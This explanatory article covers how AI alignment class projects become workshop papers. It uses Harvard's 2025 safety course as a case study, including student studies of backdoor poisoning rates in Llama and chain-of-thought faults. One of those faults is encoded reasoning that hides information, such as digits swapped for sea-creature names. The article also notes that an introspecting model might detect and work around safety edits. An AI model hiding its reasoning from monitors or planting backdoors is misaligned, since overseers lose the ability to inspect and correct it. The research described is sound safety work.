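# Term-length class projects on AI alignment that become workshop papers

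## How a class project reaches a workshop

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Several universities teach courses on it, and in some of these, students complete a small original research project within one academic term, usually ten to fourteen weeks. Many students stop once the project is graded, but others rewrite their report as a short paper and submit it to a workshop at one of the large machine learning conferences.

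Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals. Three of the best known, all annual, are NeurIPS (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations). A main-track paper is one that the conference itself accepts and publishes in its proceedings. Alongside the main programme, separate groups of researchers run workshops, one-day meetings on a single subject with their own calls for papers. Workshop papers are short, and the workshop's organisers review them under a lighter standard than the conference uses for main-track papers.

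### Review at a workshop and in the main track

*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, describes workshops as informal places to discuss work in progress and asks organisers to discourage authors from presenting finished work. The standard is therefore lighter, and a half-complete result with an interesting question behind it is welcome, which suits a team of students with one term to work.

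Main-track review is a longer process. Under the NeurIPS (2026) *Main Track Handbook*, authors submit up to nine pages without their names, and the reviewers are also anonymous. Each reviewer rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, then gives an overall score from 1 to 6. An area chair, the senior person in charge of a batch of papers, summarizes what might change the decision. The authors answer the reviews, and everyone discusses the answers before the chair decides.

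Workshop organisers choose how much of this process to copy. At the Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2025, reviewers did not know the authors' names, and authors could not reply to reviews. A student whose reviewer has misread the paper may therefore have no way to say so, but a rejection does little harm because the student can submit the same paper to another workshop a few months later. The ICML workshop took papers of up to four or eight pages, while an ICLR 2026 workshop on trustworthy AI set limits of four and nine, according to a call that UC San Diego posted.

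A workshop paper can also go to a full conference. All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, which means they do not appear in the proceedings or count as formal publications, so authors can still publish the work elsewhere. The *Call for Papers* for AI for Meta-Science, a NeurIPS 2026 workshop on AI in the scientific process, states this. The two submissions can overlap. In spring 2026, for example, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop invited papers that were under review at NeurIPS (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

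Non-archival papers can still be public. ICLR requires workshop organisers to post every accepted paper on OpenReview, the website these conferences use to handle submissions. Some workshops also publish archival papers. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers*, for an interpretability workshop in computational linguistics, offers a non-archival format alongside one whose papers appear in the proceedings. If a workshop paper is archival, NeurIPS reviewers treat it as prior work when the same authors submit a longer version, which may then look too incremental to accept.

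### How many workshops there are, and who may run them

NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting, with 48 workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta (NeurIPS, 2026, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops*). ICLR (2026) accepted 40 of 135 valid proposals, as many as it had rooms for. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) describe how they chose 44 workshops from 247 proposals, up from about 150 proposals the year before. The three conferences accepted 186 workshops in total for 2026.

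To protect quality, NeurIPS also limited each workshop to eight organisers in 2026 and barred anyone from being an organiser on more than two proposals; five cases broke these rules. A separate rule, which affects students more directly, bars organisers and anyone with a close personal or professional tie to them from submitting papers to their workshop. Zamzmi and colleagues give an organiser's PhD student or postdoc as examples but do not mention students who only took an organiser's class, so a team in that position would do well to ask first.

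Few of these workshops have "AI safety" in the title. ICML discouraged proposers from using it in 2026 because so broad a topic would not set a proposal apart, so alignment work appears under narrower titles. Likely venues in the full list from NeurIPS (2026) include *Agents in the Wild*, *Interpretability as a Science*, *Trustworthy AI Evaluation* and *Who Verifies the Agents?*, all in Sydney, and *Can We Trust the Judge?*, on the evaluation of language models, in Atlanta. ICML 2026 had workshops on mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations go on inside a trained network), technical AI governance and pluralistic alignment.

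### Four terms that reviewers use

Suppose a woman believes a herbal tea helps her sleep and wants to test this. On some nights she drinks the tea, and on others she drinks plain hot water from the same cup at the same hour. The hot-water nights are her control condition, a run identical to the experiment except for the one thing she is testing. She should also compare the tea with a baseline, the simplest alternative method or explanation, such as going to bed half an hour earlier. If that works just as well, there is little reason to buy the tea. If she keeps careful records for two months and the tea makes no difference, she has a negative result, meaning a well-run experiment that does not find the expected effect or that shows an earlier claim to be wrong. If she posts her write-up online before any expert has reviewed it, it is a preprint.

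If students took careless notes for two weeks and found no difference, that would not count as a negative result, because careless notes could hide a real difference. A class project can have trouble establishing a negative result because time may run out before the students can tell whether the effect is missing or their code is wrong. NeurIPS lets main-track authors choose "Negative Results" as a contribution type, but warns that it expects the bar to be high.

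### From proposal to poster

A project begins with a proposal, a short document in which a team states its question, its method, and the models and data it will need. Course staff help narrow the question to one the team can answer with the people, time and money available. Some projects stop here because they need a model the students cannot access or more computing than the course will pay for.

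Experiments fill the middle of the term. Code fails, runs take longer than planned, and the effect the team hoped for may not appear. A less obvious risk is getting a promising result in the last week, with no time left to run the control or the baseline. Such a project can still earn a decent grade, but reviewers will notice what is missing. In its handbook, NeurIPS instructs area chairs to point authors to the faults that would determine the decision on their paper, and gives two examples: an incorrect proof of the main theorem and a missing critical baseline.

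The class report comes next. Students write it for a grader, who knows the assignment and wants to see what they learned. Workshop reviewers have never heard of the course and want to know what is new or what the students have checked, so the team has to rewrite the report for them. Nobody gets credit for this work, and if no one on the team wants to do it, even a good project ends there.

Some teams then post a preprint, usually on arXiv, a public server for research papers. They can just as well wait until the workshop has decided. Until January 2026, a first-time author needed only an email address from a reputable university or research institution. Since 21 January, first-time authors have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Jones, 2026). Students usually ask the instructor or a teaching assistant who has published, and it is easier to ask while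 the course is still running.

arXiv suspends authors for a year when a preprint contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist (CERN Courier, 2026). It typically holds all co-authors responsible, so one student's unchecked bibliography could get the whole team suspended, including any instructor listed as an author.

Every author should have an OpenReview account well before the workshop deadline. NeurIPS says that new accounts with a university email address become active automatically, while others can wait up to two weeks for moderation. ICLR warns of two weeks or longer for its 2027 meeting. The team also needs a workshop whose topic fits and a paper that stays within the page limit and omits the authors' names. Organisers can reject a submission before it is reviewed, which is called a desk rejection, and submissions that reach reviewers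 can still be rejected.

ICLR encourages a format that suits class projects well. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues ask workshops to open a track for tiny or short papers that welcomes, among other things, follow-up experiments on published papers and re-analyses of them. The track allows AI assistance but not papers written mainly by an AI system.

Most accepted papers become posters, and the authors stand beside them for an hour or two to answer questions. The obstacle to attending is money, and sometimes a visa. The 2026 workshops of the three conferences were in Rio de Janeiro, Seoul, Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. Each ICML workshop gets five free registrations, but organisers usually give them to invited speakers. ICLR offers financial assistance, and an early decision from the workshop is important for getting it. Its workshop organisers may also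 display a poster for an author who cannot attend because of exceptional circumstances.

A few projects grow into a longer paper for the main track, where term-length work is hard to get accepted. At NeurIPS, reviewers may score a technically solid paper just below the acceptance line if its evaluation is limited, and weak evaluation leads to a reject score. If a team sets its project aside for a year, it must also compare its work with what other groups have published in the meantime, which in alignment can be a lot. For the 2026 round, NeurIPS asked authors to treat papers that appeared online before March of that year as prior work.

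### The calendar

Conferences don't set their deadlines around university terms. The table lists the dates that the conferences suggest to their workshops and roughly how far each date falls from the end of a course, assuming that fall courses end in mid-December and spring courses in mid-May. The ICLR 2026 dates come from the conference's call for workshops.

| Conference | Suggested submission date | Decisions due by | Workshop days | Distance from the end of term |
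|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, Rio de Janeiro | 30 January 2026 | 1 March | 26–27 April | six to seven weeks after a fall course |
| ICML 2026, Seoul | 24 April 2026 | 15 May | 10–11 July | over four months after a fall course; three weeks before a spring course ends |
| NeurIPS 2026, Sydney, Paris and Atlanta | 29 August 2026 | 29 September | 11–13 December | fifteen weeks after a spring course |
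| ICLR 2027, San Francisco | 1 February 2027 | 26 February | late April | about seven weeks after a fall course |

Students can submit to a workshop during the course only if they take a spring course and submit to ICML, and even then the schedule is tight. Individual workshops can depart from the suggested dates, which helps a little. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took submissions until 8 May 2026 and planned its decisions for 12 June, four weeks after ICML's own deadline for workshop decisions. Even so, a spring team would have had to finish a paper for outside reviewers at about the time its class report was due. A fall team cannot submit to that year's NeurIPS workshops because the suggested submission date falls around the start of classes.

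Students usually submit after the course is over. By then the staff have entered the grades, the teaching assistants have no more paid hours for the project, and the students have other classes or summer jobs. A team from a spring course that presents at NeurIPS does so seven months after its last class, when some of its members may have graduated. But the fifteen weeks between the end of the course and submission are longer than the term, so a team that still has an adviser and some computing budget can use them to run the controls it skipped.

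Students also choose their project before they can know which workshops will run. ICLR told proposers on 1 December 2025 which of its 2026 workshops would take place, at the end of a fall course. NeurIPS published its list on 10 August 2026, nineteen days before the suggested submission date. A workshop that suited a topic last year may not return, because all three conferences turn down most proposals and ICML says it prefers new themes to long-running series.

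### Two views of the path

Supporters of this path say that it trains researchers and checks published claims, since a student team can rerun an experiment that a busier group would never go back to. Araujo and colleagues similarly recommend varied formats as a way in for junior researchers. Opponents say that class projects add thin papers to a system whose reviewers are already overloaded. NeurIPS wants three reviews for every workshop paper and no more than three papers for any reviewer, so a workshop needs at least as many reviewers as submissions, and submissions to one interpretability workshop more than doubled in seven months. Both views could be right about the same paper, which may teach the students a good deal and still waste the time of three reviewers. Choosing between them takes evidence on what students learn, whether their results hold up, and how many hours instructors and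 reviewers spend.

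## Harvard's AI safety course: nineteen projects in one month

Harvard offered its first course on AI safety, CS 2881r, in the fall of 2025. Boaz Barak, a computer science professor who also works part time on OpenAI's alignment team, taught it with four graduate teaching fellows. The class met once a week for nearly three hours, and guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere gave many of the lectures. The staff have since posted recordings, project abstracts and student evaluations online. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, also wrote a candid account for people who want to run a similar course, *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*. Few class-project courses are this well documented, although there is little record of what happened to the papers afterwards.

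### Getting a place

Barak capped the class, partly to keep discussion workable and partly because computing was limited. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), he asked applicants from Harvard or MIT to finish a "homework zero" by 4 August, a month before the first lecture. They had to reproduce a variant of emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Applicants got starter code and could claim back up to $40 for computing.

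In all, 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 ended up in the class. The staff chose them based on the homework, their interest and their background. Rinberg does not say how many people did the homework, so it is unclear how many it ruled out. He puts the class at 69 when he counts survey responses, while Harvard's official evaluation has 65. Neither source explains the difference, but cross-registered MIT students or late withdrawals might account for it.

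About half the students were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students, perhaps a fifth of them doing PhDs. Some already worked on AI safety. Jay Chooi, who wrote a post on the first lecture with Siwek and Wang, was by then helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group.

An entry test like this one moves some of the teaching to the summer, since admitted students have already tried to reproduce a published result before the first class. It also limits what other universities can infer from the projects. Rinberg thinks the course would have gone less well as an undergraduate class, because the staff's guidance was loose and relied on students who wanted to learn.

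### A replication, then a project

For the mid-term assignment, each group recreated one of five staff-suggested papers and added what Rinberg calls a "small open-ended twist", such as a different style of prompt or another model. Replication is a sensible place for beginners to start because it gives them a published result to check their own against, which students who start from their own question don't have. If the results differ, the group can look for a mistake in its code. Once they match, a twist that changes the result is probably evidence about the original claim.

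Final projects were either self-contained or open-ended. A self-contained project was a longer version of the mid-term, in which students recreated a known result and changed something about the original method. Open-ended projects were for students who hoped to keep working on the question after the course. The staff graded open-ended projects mainly on whether the group had a plausible account of how the result would make AI safer, a well-designed evaluation and a proper review of earlier work. The two kinds could overlap. Rinberg gives a project on AI-induced psychosis as an example of the open-ended kind, though its title begins with a study reproduction.

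Alongside the graded work, a group of about four students volunteered nearly every week to run a small experiment on the lecture topic and present it in 15 minutes. Barak had worried that the groups would not have time to do anything. A month into the term, he wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025) that the experiments were working well, and that researchers may find it more useful to hear about dead ends than finished products. The presentations earned no credit, which Rinberg would change.

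### Four weeks and up to $500

The final projects started in early November. About two weeks later, each group had to meet a teaching fellow and write a one-page proposal. The paper, five to ten pages in the NeurIPS format, was due on 3 December, and students brought printed posters to class on 10 December. A group that chose its question only at the proposal stage had around two weeks, including Thanksgiving, to run its experiments and write them up. The first change Rinberg lists for future courses is to start the projects earlier.

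Students worked an average of only about five and a half hours a week outside class, according to 32 answers in the official evaluation (Harvard, 2025). One student reported working one or two hours in ordinary weeks and 10 to 15 hours in total on the projects and experiments. If that was typical, a team of three spent at most 30 to 45 hours on its paper, roughly one person's working week. However, AI tools let students do more in those hours. On the course page, Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), the staff encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could and said they would expect more ambitious projects in return.

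The course reimbursed about $50 per group for the mid-term and up to $500 for each final project, and most students used much less. Rinberg counts about 23 final projects, so they could have cost at most about $11,500. The entry test could have cost nearly as much, $10,960, if all 274 people had done the homework and claimed the full $40. A university that wanted to copy the course cheaply could probably find a few thousand dollars for computing, but it would probably have more trouble finding people to supervise the projects.

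### What supervision cost

Every group had to meet a teaching fellow once. Most chose Rinberg, who says he was the fellow most committed to AI safety, and he had to strictly limit each meeting to 30 minutes. He thinks the meetings worked because groups had to show up and so prepared, and because he knew the subject well enough to get up to speed quickly. The proposals also went to the whole class, but few students seem to have read each other's. He believes the proposals were useful mainly because they made people write something down.

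Rinberg says he spent a lot of time on the course but not how many hours, so the hours below are an estimate. The estimate covers the nineteen projects on Harvard's public page. It assumes four weekly meetings of 30 minutes between early November and the deadline, and one hour to read and comment on a draft. In the last column, "most groups" means thirteen of the nineteen.

| Arrangement (estimated hours) | Per group | All nineteen groups | Each fellow, if four share equally | One fellow with thirteen groups |
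|---|---|---|---|---|
| One required meeting | 0.5 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Weekly meetings | 2 | 38 | 9.5 | 26 |
| Weekly meetings and comments on one draft | 3 | 57 | 14.3 | 39 |

With 23 groups, the last total rises to 69 hours. These figures exclude grading, Slack messages and help with broken code, which could easily double them.

Meeting each group once takes under ten hours for the whole class. Weekly meetings and a round of comments, which are closer to what a student would get from a research adviser, take six times as long. Four fellows could manage that at three or four hours a week each if the groups divided themselves evenly. They didn't, and a fellow with thirteen groups would have needed about ten hours a week for supervision, on top of a PhD. A fifth fellow would help only if students wanted to talk to that person, so a department planning such a course should probably look for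 two fellows who know alignment research well before it looks for four who do not.

### Grading and the list of topics

Rinberg wanted assignments that were "hard to do and easy to verify", and found that asking students to recreate a paper's headline figure came fairly close. A grader can compare the two charts side by side. The staff also required a meaningful extension, so that a group could not just run a coding agent on the paper's original code. He acknowledged that future AI tools might make even this too easy, and the tools have improved a great deal in the year since.

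Open-ended projects take longer to grade than replications because there is no original chart to compare with. The grader has to judge whether the evaluation was sound and the idea was new, much as a workshop reviewer would. Students also found it harder to know what the staff wanted because some rubrics were not ready when the assignments went out. Even on the mid-term replication, one group had to ask near the deadline how closely its results needed to match the published ones.

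Rinberg also collected project ideas from other researchers and wrote them up as a long list. About five of the 23 projects came from it, including two on a question that interested him, which was how to identify the model that produced a piece of text when one can only send it queries. He is not sure the list was worth the effort, but he would do it again because groups may have used the proposals as examples for their own. Students who chose their own topics tended to pick ones that had seemed exciting in class. A favourite was persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. At least three of the nineteen projects deal with personas or personality.

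### What the students made

Harvard's *Student Final Projects* (2025) lists a title and abstract for each of the nineteen projects. The numbers in the abstracts are the students' own and predate any outside review.

Rinberg describes many AI safety papers as having the flavour of "we tried a thing and it worked". He thinks academics are well placed to find out when such results break and would like universities to do so. Several teams in the course did this. One tested persona vectors as a safety tool and found that fine-tuning a model towards one trait affected similar traits more strongly, but with inconsistencies that would make the vectors hard to rely on. Another studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even when that output, such as a list of numbers, has nothing to do with the trait. The team found that the effect was fragile and depended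 on exactly how the numbers were written.

A study of backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, may have the most careful design in the collection. The students fine-tuned 175 copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with about eleven copies at each of sixteen rates of poisoned training data. The backdoor reached half strength when 3.6% of the data was poisoned. Near that threshold, identical training data produced a working backdoor in some runs and none in others. A team that trained only one model per rate would have mistaken this chance variation for a finding. The students also call theirs the first systematic study of its kind. That claim is difficult to establish in a month, and workshop reviewers would want to check it.

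One fingerprinting team told GPT-4.1 apart from Llama-3.2-3B at least 90% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, and a large commercial model and a very small open one are probably easy to distinguish, so the abstract leaves open how well the method works on harder pairs. The second fingerprinting team had a harder task and reached 89% accuracy across seven models. A team that tried an alternative to reinforcement learning was more open about its limits. Its method avoided reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring, but only within a narrow band of settings.

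### What the students thought

Of the 65 students on Harvard's list, 44 (68%) answered at least part of the official evaluation. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, against a department average of 3.99. On the staff's own anonymous form, 21 of 69 students (30%) responded, and Rinberg used ChatGPT to summarize their answers. Students who liked a course may be more willing to fill in its forms, so the true averages could be somewhat lower.

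Respondents rated feedback on their work lowest among the general course questions. It scored 3.59, just under the department's 3.68, and nine of the 32 who answered called it fair or unsatisfactory. Some praised detailed comments on their projects, while another had received "barely any feedback". This is roughly what one would expect if each group was guaranteed only one meeting.

Students' most common complaint about the projects was that they started too late. One student pointed out that the projects were not on the syllabus at the start of the semester and clashed with a team project in another course. Another wrote that requirements or deadlines had changed with less than a week to go, and said this was because one hardworking fellow had devised the assignments while Barak and the others were "rather tuned-out". Many respondents praised Barak warmly, so this was not the general view,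 but it fits Rinberg's account of where the groups went for help.

Harvard also asked students whether the course had included assignments they could develop into talks or publications, and 23 of the 29 who answered gave the top mark. They answered in December, when hardly anyone could yet have submitted a paper, so the figure measures their opinion of the assignments, not how many went on to publish. 18 of 32 said the course had affected their career plans quite a bit or very much.

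### The project with eight authors

Where Harvard names a project's members, the group usually has between one and four, but one group has eight. Its class project, "House, G.P.T.", is about chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it, which works only if the written reasoning really leads to the answer. The team posted a preprint on 14 February 2026, ten weeks after the class deadline. The preprint, *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King et al., 2026), describes three ways the written reasoning can fail to do so. In post-hoc rationalization, the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. In encoded reasoning, the text carries hidden information, like a private code. In internalized reasoning, the model does the work in its internal computations, and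 the visible text is filler.

They designed one test for each. All three start from the probability that the model gives its answer after its own reasoning. They then change the reasoning and measure how far that probability moves. For the necessity test, they tell the model not to reason at all. If p is the original probability and q is the new one, the score is

Necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

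The score is close to 1 when the answer becomes very unlikely without the reasoning, and 0 when nothing changes. For example, it is 0.91 if p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. The paraphrasability test uses another model to reword the reasoning. This should barely affect a healthy model's answer, so its score stays near 0, while a model that relies on a code gets a negative score. The substantivity test replaces the reasoning with irrelevant text, which should make a healthy model's answer much less likely.

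The formula gives odd results when the model is nearly certain. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.90, necessity is 0.83, which makes the model look heavily reliant on its reasoning, even though it would almost always have given the same answer without it.

To check whether the tests work, Liu and colleagues built models with known faults. They fine-tuned an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on 5,000 examples from each of three kinds of puzzle: rearranging a string of ones and zeros, counting days on a calendar, and finding the largest island on a grid. They chose puzzles that another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. One version trained on ordinary reasoning and served as the control. A second learned to write in code, with digits replaced by sea creatures in the island puzzle (0 is "plankton" and 9 is "kraken"). A third learned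 to give correct answers after reasoning about the wrong puzzle. A fourth trained on prompts that already contained the answer, so any reasoning had to be a justification.

Each test detected the fault it was meant for, and the gap between the faulty model and the control generally widened during training. The exception was paraphrasability, where the signal was weak and faded after the early stages of training. Across different paraphrasing set-ups, the coded model's average score lay between −0.020 and −0.048 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the spread of scores was at least as large as the average. The necessity result is less impressive than it looks, because when the team told the fourth model not to reason, the prompt still contained the answer, so the model could copy it. The team acknowledges that nobody has a way to confirm that any model's reasoning is healthy, and that the control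 only shows what the model did before they introduced a fault.

The conclusions also changed between December and February. The class abstract reports that the warning signs are strongest early in training and recommends the tests as early indicators. The preprint reports that the signs appear at different speeds for different faults, so it recommends testing throughout training.

### How much of it was coursework

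Only the first author, Manqing Liu, lists a Harvard affiliation in the preprint. The other seven list ERA Cambridge, Imperial College London, McGill and Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, England. The correspondence address is also Geodesic's. Barak opened the course only to Harvard and MIT students, so those seven were almost certainly not enrolled.

Liu also had research experience. Liu's home page describes a fourth-year PhD candidate in causal machine learning who had already had a poster accepted at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. In the post *What can Wittgenstein teach us about LLM safety research*, Liu calls entering AI safety the biggest event of 2025 and describes designing the tests with collaborators at Geodesic, but does not mention the course.

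Those collaborators had started work on related questions before the class projects began. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025), Puria Radmard, another of the authors, was already co-leading a team studying whether chain-of-thought reflects a model's real reasoning, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded part of its work. Radmard and two other authors also mentored a different chain-of-thought project, *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, through a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors. The diagnosis project may have begun in a similar way, but there is no direct evidence for that.

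Seven of the eight authors came from outside the course, and very likely most of the supervision did too. The course may have supplied a deadline, some money and staff comments. Its share of the work can't be quantified, because nobody has published a breakdown of who ran which experiments or when. The paper is therefore weak evidence of what students can do in a month with one required meeting, and better evidence for joining an established research team while taking a class.

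### How many became papers

Harvard's project page and Rinberg's account both stop at the end of the course, so neither records which groups later posted a preprint or submitted to a workshop. At least two of the nineteen projects continued. One was the chain-of-thought project, and the other was on whether models can detect concepts that researchers plant in their activations, which its authors later revised into a paper. The other seventeen are hard to trace because titles often change between a class report and a preprint, and the page names no authors for nine of the projects. Some of the seventeen may well have been published, so two is a minimum and can't be used to estimate a success rate.

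The students' eleven posts on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, are easier to find. The list at LessWrong's *CS 2881r* (2025) includes lecture summaries and an experiment on emergent misalignment that Valerio Pepe posted ten days after the first class. Rinberg encouraged the posts, and put the papers and posters online, because public work helps students who want jobs in the field.

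The students had a reasonable amount of time to prepare a workshop paper. ICLR's suggested workshop deadline was just over seven weeks after the poster session, and they had spent less time than that on the projects themselves. The staff could find out who kept working during that time with a short survey of about 70 former students.

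## One Harvard project from class report to revised paper

Ely Hahami, Lavik Jain and Ishaan Sinha, three students in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), asked whether a language model can notice when researchers tamper with its internal computations. The course lists their report as "Feeling the Strength but Not the Source". They posted it as a preprint in December 2025 and replaced it in March 2026 with a revision that has two more authors and a different main finding. Between the two versions they ran a control, which showed that the model's apparent ability to detect tampering was a general drift towards answering "yes".

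### Anthropic's claim

They tested a claim by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He first published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) on Anthropic's website in the fall of 2025, so it was weeks old when the class reports were due. Lindsey told a Claude model that he could plant "thoughts" in its network, planted one on some trials, and asked whether the model noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 answered yes and named the planted concept on about 20% of trials.

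In this research, introspection means that a model accurately reports on its own internal states. If models could do this reliably, researchers could ask a model why it did something and have some reason to trust the reply. But researchers also sometimes alter a model's internal states to make it safer, and a model that could introspect might detect the change and work around it.

Outsiders cannot change Claude's internals, so the students ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta publishes.

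### How to add a concept to a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B carries a list of 4,096 numbers through 32 layers, and each layer adds to those numbers. These lists are the model's activations. Activation steering changes them while the model runs, without changing the input text.

The researcher first needs a list of numbers that stands for a concept. To get one for "dust", the students ran the model on that word and recorded the activations at one layer. They did the same for 100 unrelated words, such as "gondolas" and "bacon", and subtracted the average:

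v = a(dust) − average of a(unrelated words)

Here a is the activation at the chosen layer, and v is the concept vector. For abstract concepts they compared sentences instead, so "betrayal" came from 20 sentences like "He betrayed my trust" and 20 like "He respected my trust". They then divided the vector by its own length, so that every concept had a vector u of length 1:

u = v / |v|

During the experiment, they added this vector to the activation h of each chosen token, multiplied by a strength α:

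new h = h + α × u

Suppose a model used two numbers per token instead of 4,096. If "dust" gives (4, 6) and the unrelated words average (1, 2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). At strength 4, the researcher adds (2.4, 3.2) to the numbers for each chosen token. The strength has to be large enough to have a visible effect, but not so large that the model writes nonsense.

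### The December version

The students tested Llama with six kinds of prompt: a copy of Anthropic's, two multiple-choice versions, two open-ended ones, and a question about how strong the injection was. They ran each kind in 480 settings, combining ten concepts, four layers (9, 12, 15 and 18), three strengths (4, 9 and 16), two ways of building the vector, and two choices of which tokens to change. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, graded the replies.

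With Anthropic's prompt, Llama noticed and named the concept 20% of the time, about as often as Claude. The result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and the students called it fragile. Llama also gave one fixed reply per setting, so each combination of layer, strength, vector type and tokens had only ten trials, one per concept. A 20% success rate at a single combination would mean two concepts out of ten.

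Llama did better on the strength question. It had to call the injection weak, moderate, strong or very strong, and it was right up to 70% of the time. A model that always answered "moderate" would have scored 33%, rather than the 25% that four options suggest, because the students used only three strengths, which counted as weak, moderate and very strong. The 70% is well above that, though it is the best result from many settings.

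According to the December appendix, the students shuffled the multiple-choice options so that a preference for one letter would not raise the score. They also told the grader to reject replies that named the concept before claiming to notice anything. But the appendix lists no run at strength zero, no random vector of the same length, and no unrelated question asked under the same injection. Without the last of these, the students could not tell whether the model answered "yes" because it had noticed something or because the injection made "yes" more likely for any question.

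### Why a "yes" was not evidence

In the March version, the students asked Llama whether it had detected an injected thought and told it to answer only YES or NO. Apparent detection reached 97.3% when they injected at layer 0, the earliest layer. They then repeated the injection and changed only the question, asking whether the Earth is flat, whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and whether the model believes that 1+1=3. The answer to each of these factual questions is plainly no.

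They compared the two cases by logits. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token it knows a score, and that score is the logit. A higher logit means a more likely token. For a yes-or-no question, the useful number is the gap between the two:

gap = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the chance of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a negative gap means the model is more likely to answer "no". The table shows the effect of an injection that adds 3.2 to the gap on both kinds of question. The starting gaps are invented for illustration.

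| Question | Gap before | Chance of "yes" before | Gap after | Chance of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −2 | 12% | +1.2 | 77% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −8 | 0.03% | −4.8 | 0.8% |

Someone who only counted answers would see the model start to report the injection while still answering the Earth question correctly, and would probably conclude that it had detected something. The logits show that the injection pushed both answers in the same direction but flipped only the one that was already close to the threshold.

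The students found almost exactly this. The gap moved towards "yes" by 3.19 logits on one question and 3.22 on the other, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. If the model had been detecting the injection, the gap should have moved further on the detection question than on the one about the Earth. Detection isn't needed to explain the shifts, so the claim fails for this model and this kind of question.

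Lindsey also checked for this problem by injecting the same vectors before unrelated yes-or-no questions, and found no rise in "yes" answers from Claude Opus 4.1. But he counted answers, and the example above shows how a count can miss a shift. The 2026 forum post *Introspection or entropy?* makes this objection, and outsiders cannot settle it because they have no access to Claude's activations.

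The same post also raises a problem for the students' control. Its tests on 14 open models suggest that injection mostly pulls the gap towards zero, as if the model were becoming less sure of everything. Questions that start far below zero then move further than questions that start near it. Suppose an injection shrinks every gap by 40%. The question about the Earth would move from −8 to −4.8, a shift of 3.2, while the detection question would move only from −2 to −1.2, a shift of 0.8. If the detection question also moved by 3.2, the two shifts would be equal even though the extra 2.4 might be real detection.

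The near-perfect correlation makes this unlikely for the students' result, because a real signal would have had to make up the difference almost exactly at every setting. Still, anyone repeating the experiment should pick control questions whose starting gap is close to the detection question's.

A drift towards "yes" could also account for much of the 20% in December, even though Llama had to name the concept as well. The students kept injecting the vector while the model wrote its reply. A model steered towards "dust" is more likely to write "dust", so once it has answered yes, the steering can lead it to the right name.

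### Finding the altered sentence

The localization test has ten possible answers, so a drift towards "yes" would not help the model choose the right one. The model reads ten short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and the researcher injects a concept into the tokens of just one. The researcher also writes the start of the model's answer, which already claims that it detects an injected thought and stops at the word "sentence", so the model only has to supply a number. The students took whichever number from 1 to 10 had the highest logit as the answer. A model that always chose sentence 1 would be right one time in ten.

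Llama found the right sentence up to 88% of the time. In a companion test, the students injected two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. Llama answered correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Both abilities appeared only when the students injected the disturbance in early layers, and both fell to chance in later ones. The students attribute this to the distance the information has to travel from the tokens of the disturbed sentence to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on earlier ones, has to carry the signal forward, and a late injection leaves too few layers for that. The disturbance also fades as it passes through the later layers.

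Later research supports part of this account. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the same Llama model on a similar task, with ten marked tokens instead of ten sentences. They found that one attention head in layer 17 plays a large part in choosing the position. An injection after layer 17 would come too late to affect that head.

### Three months of extra work

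The students wrote the class report in about a month. The revision followed three months later and added the factual control, the localization and strength comparison tests, and the analysis of how the signal travels. Josh Kaplan and Jon Hahami joined the three original authors. There is no public breakdown of who did what, so it is unclear how much they contributed or whether any course staff kept helping.

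The new abstract opens with the negative result that a shift in logits entirely explains the apparent detection, then covers the localization tests. In December the students had presented the 20% as a successful reproduction. The revision is more useful to other researchers because it gave anyone who had run the yes-or-no test on a small model a reason to check their results.

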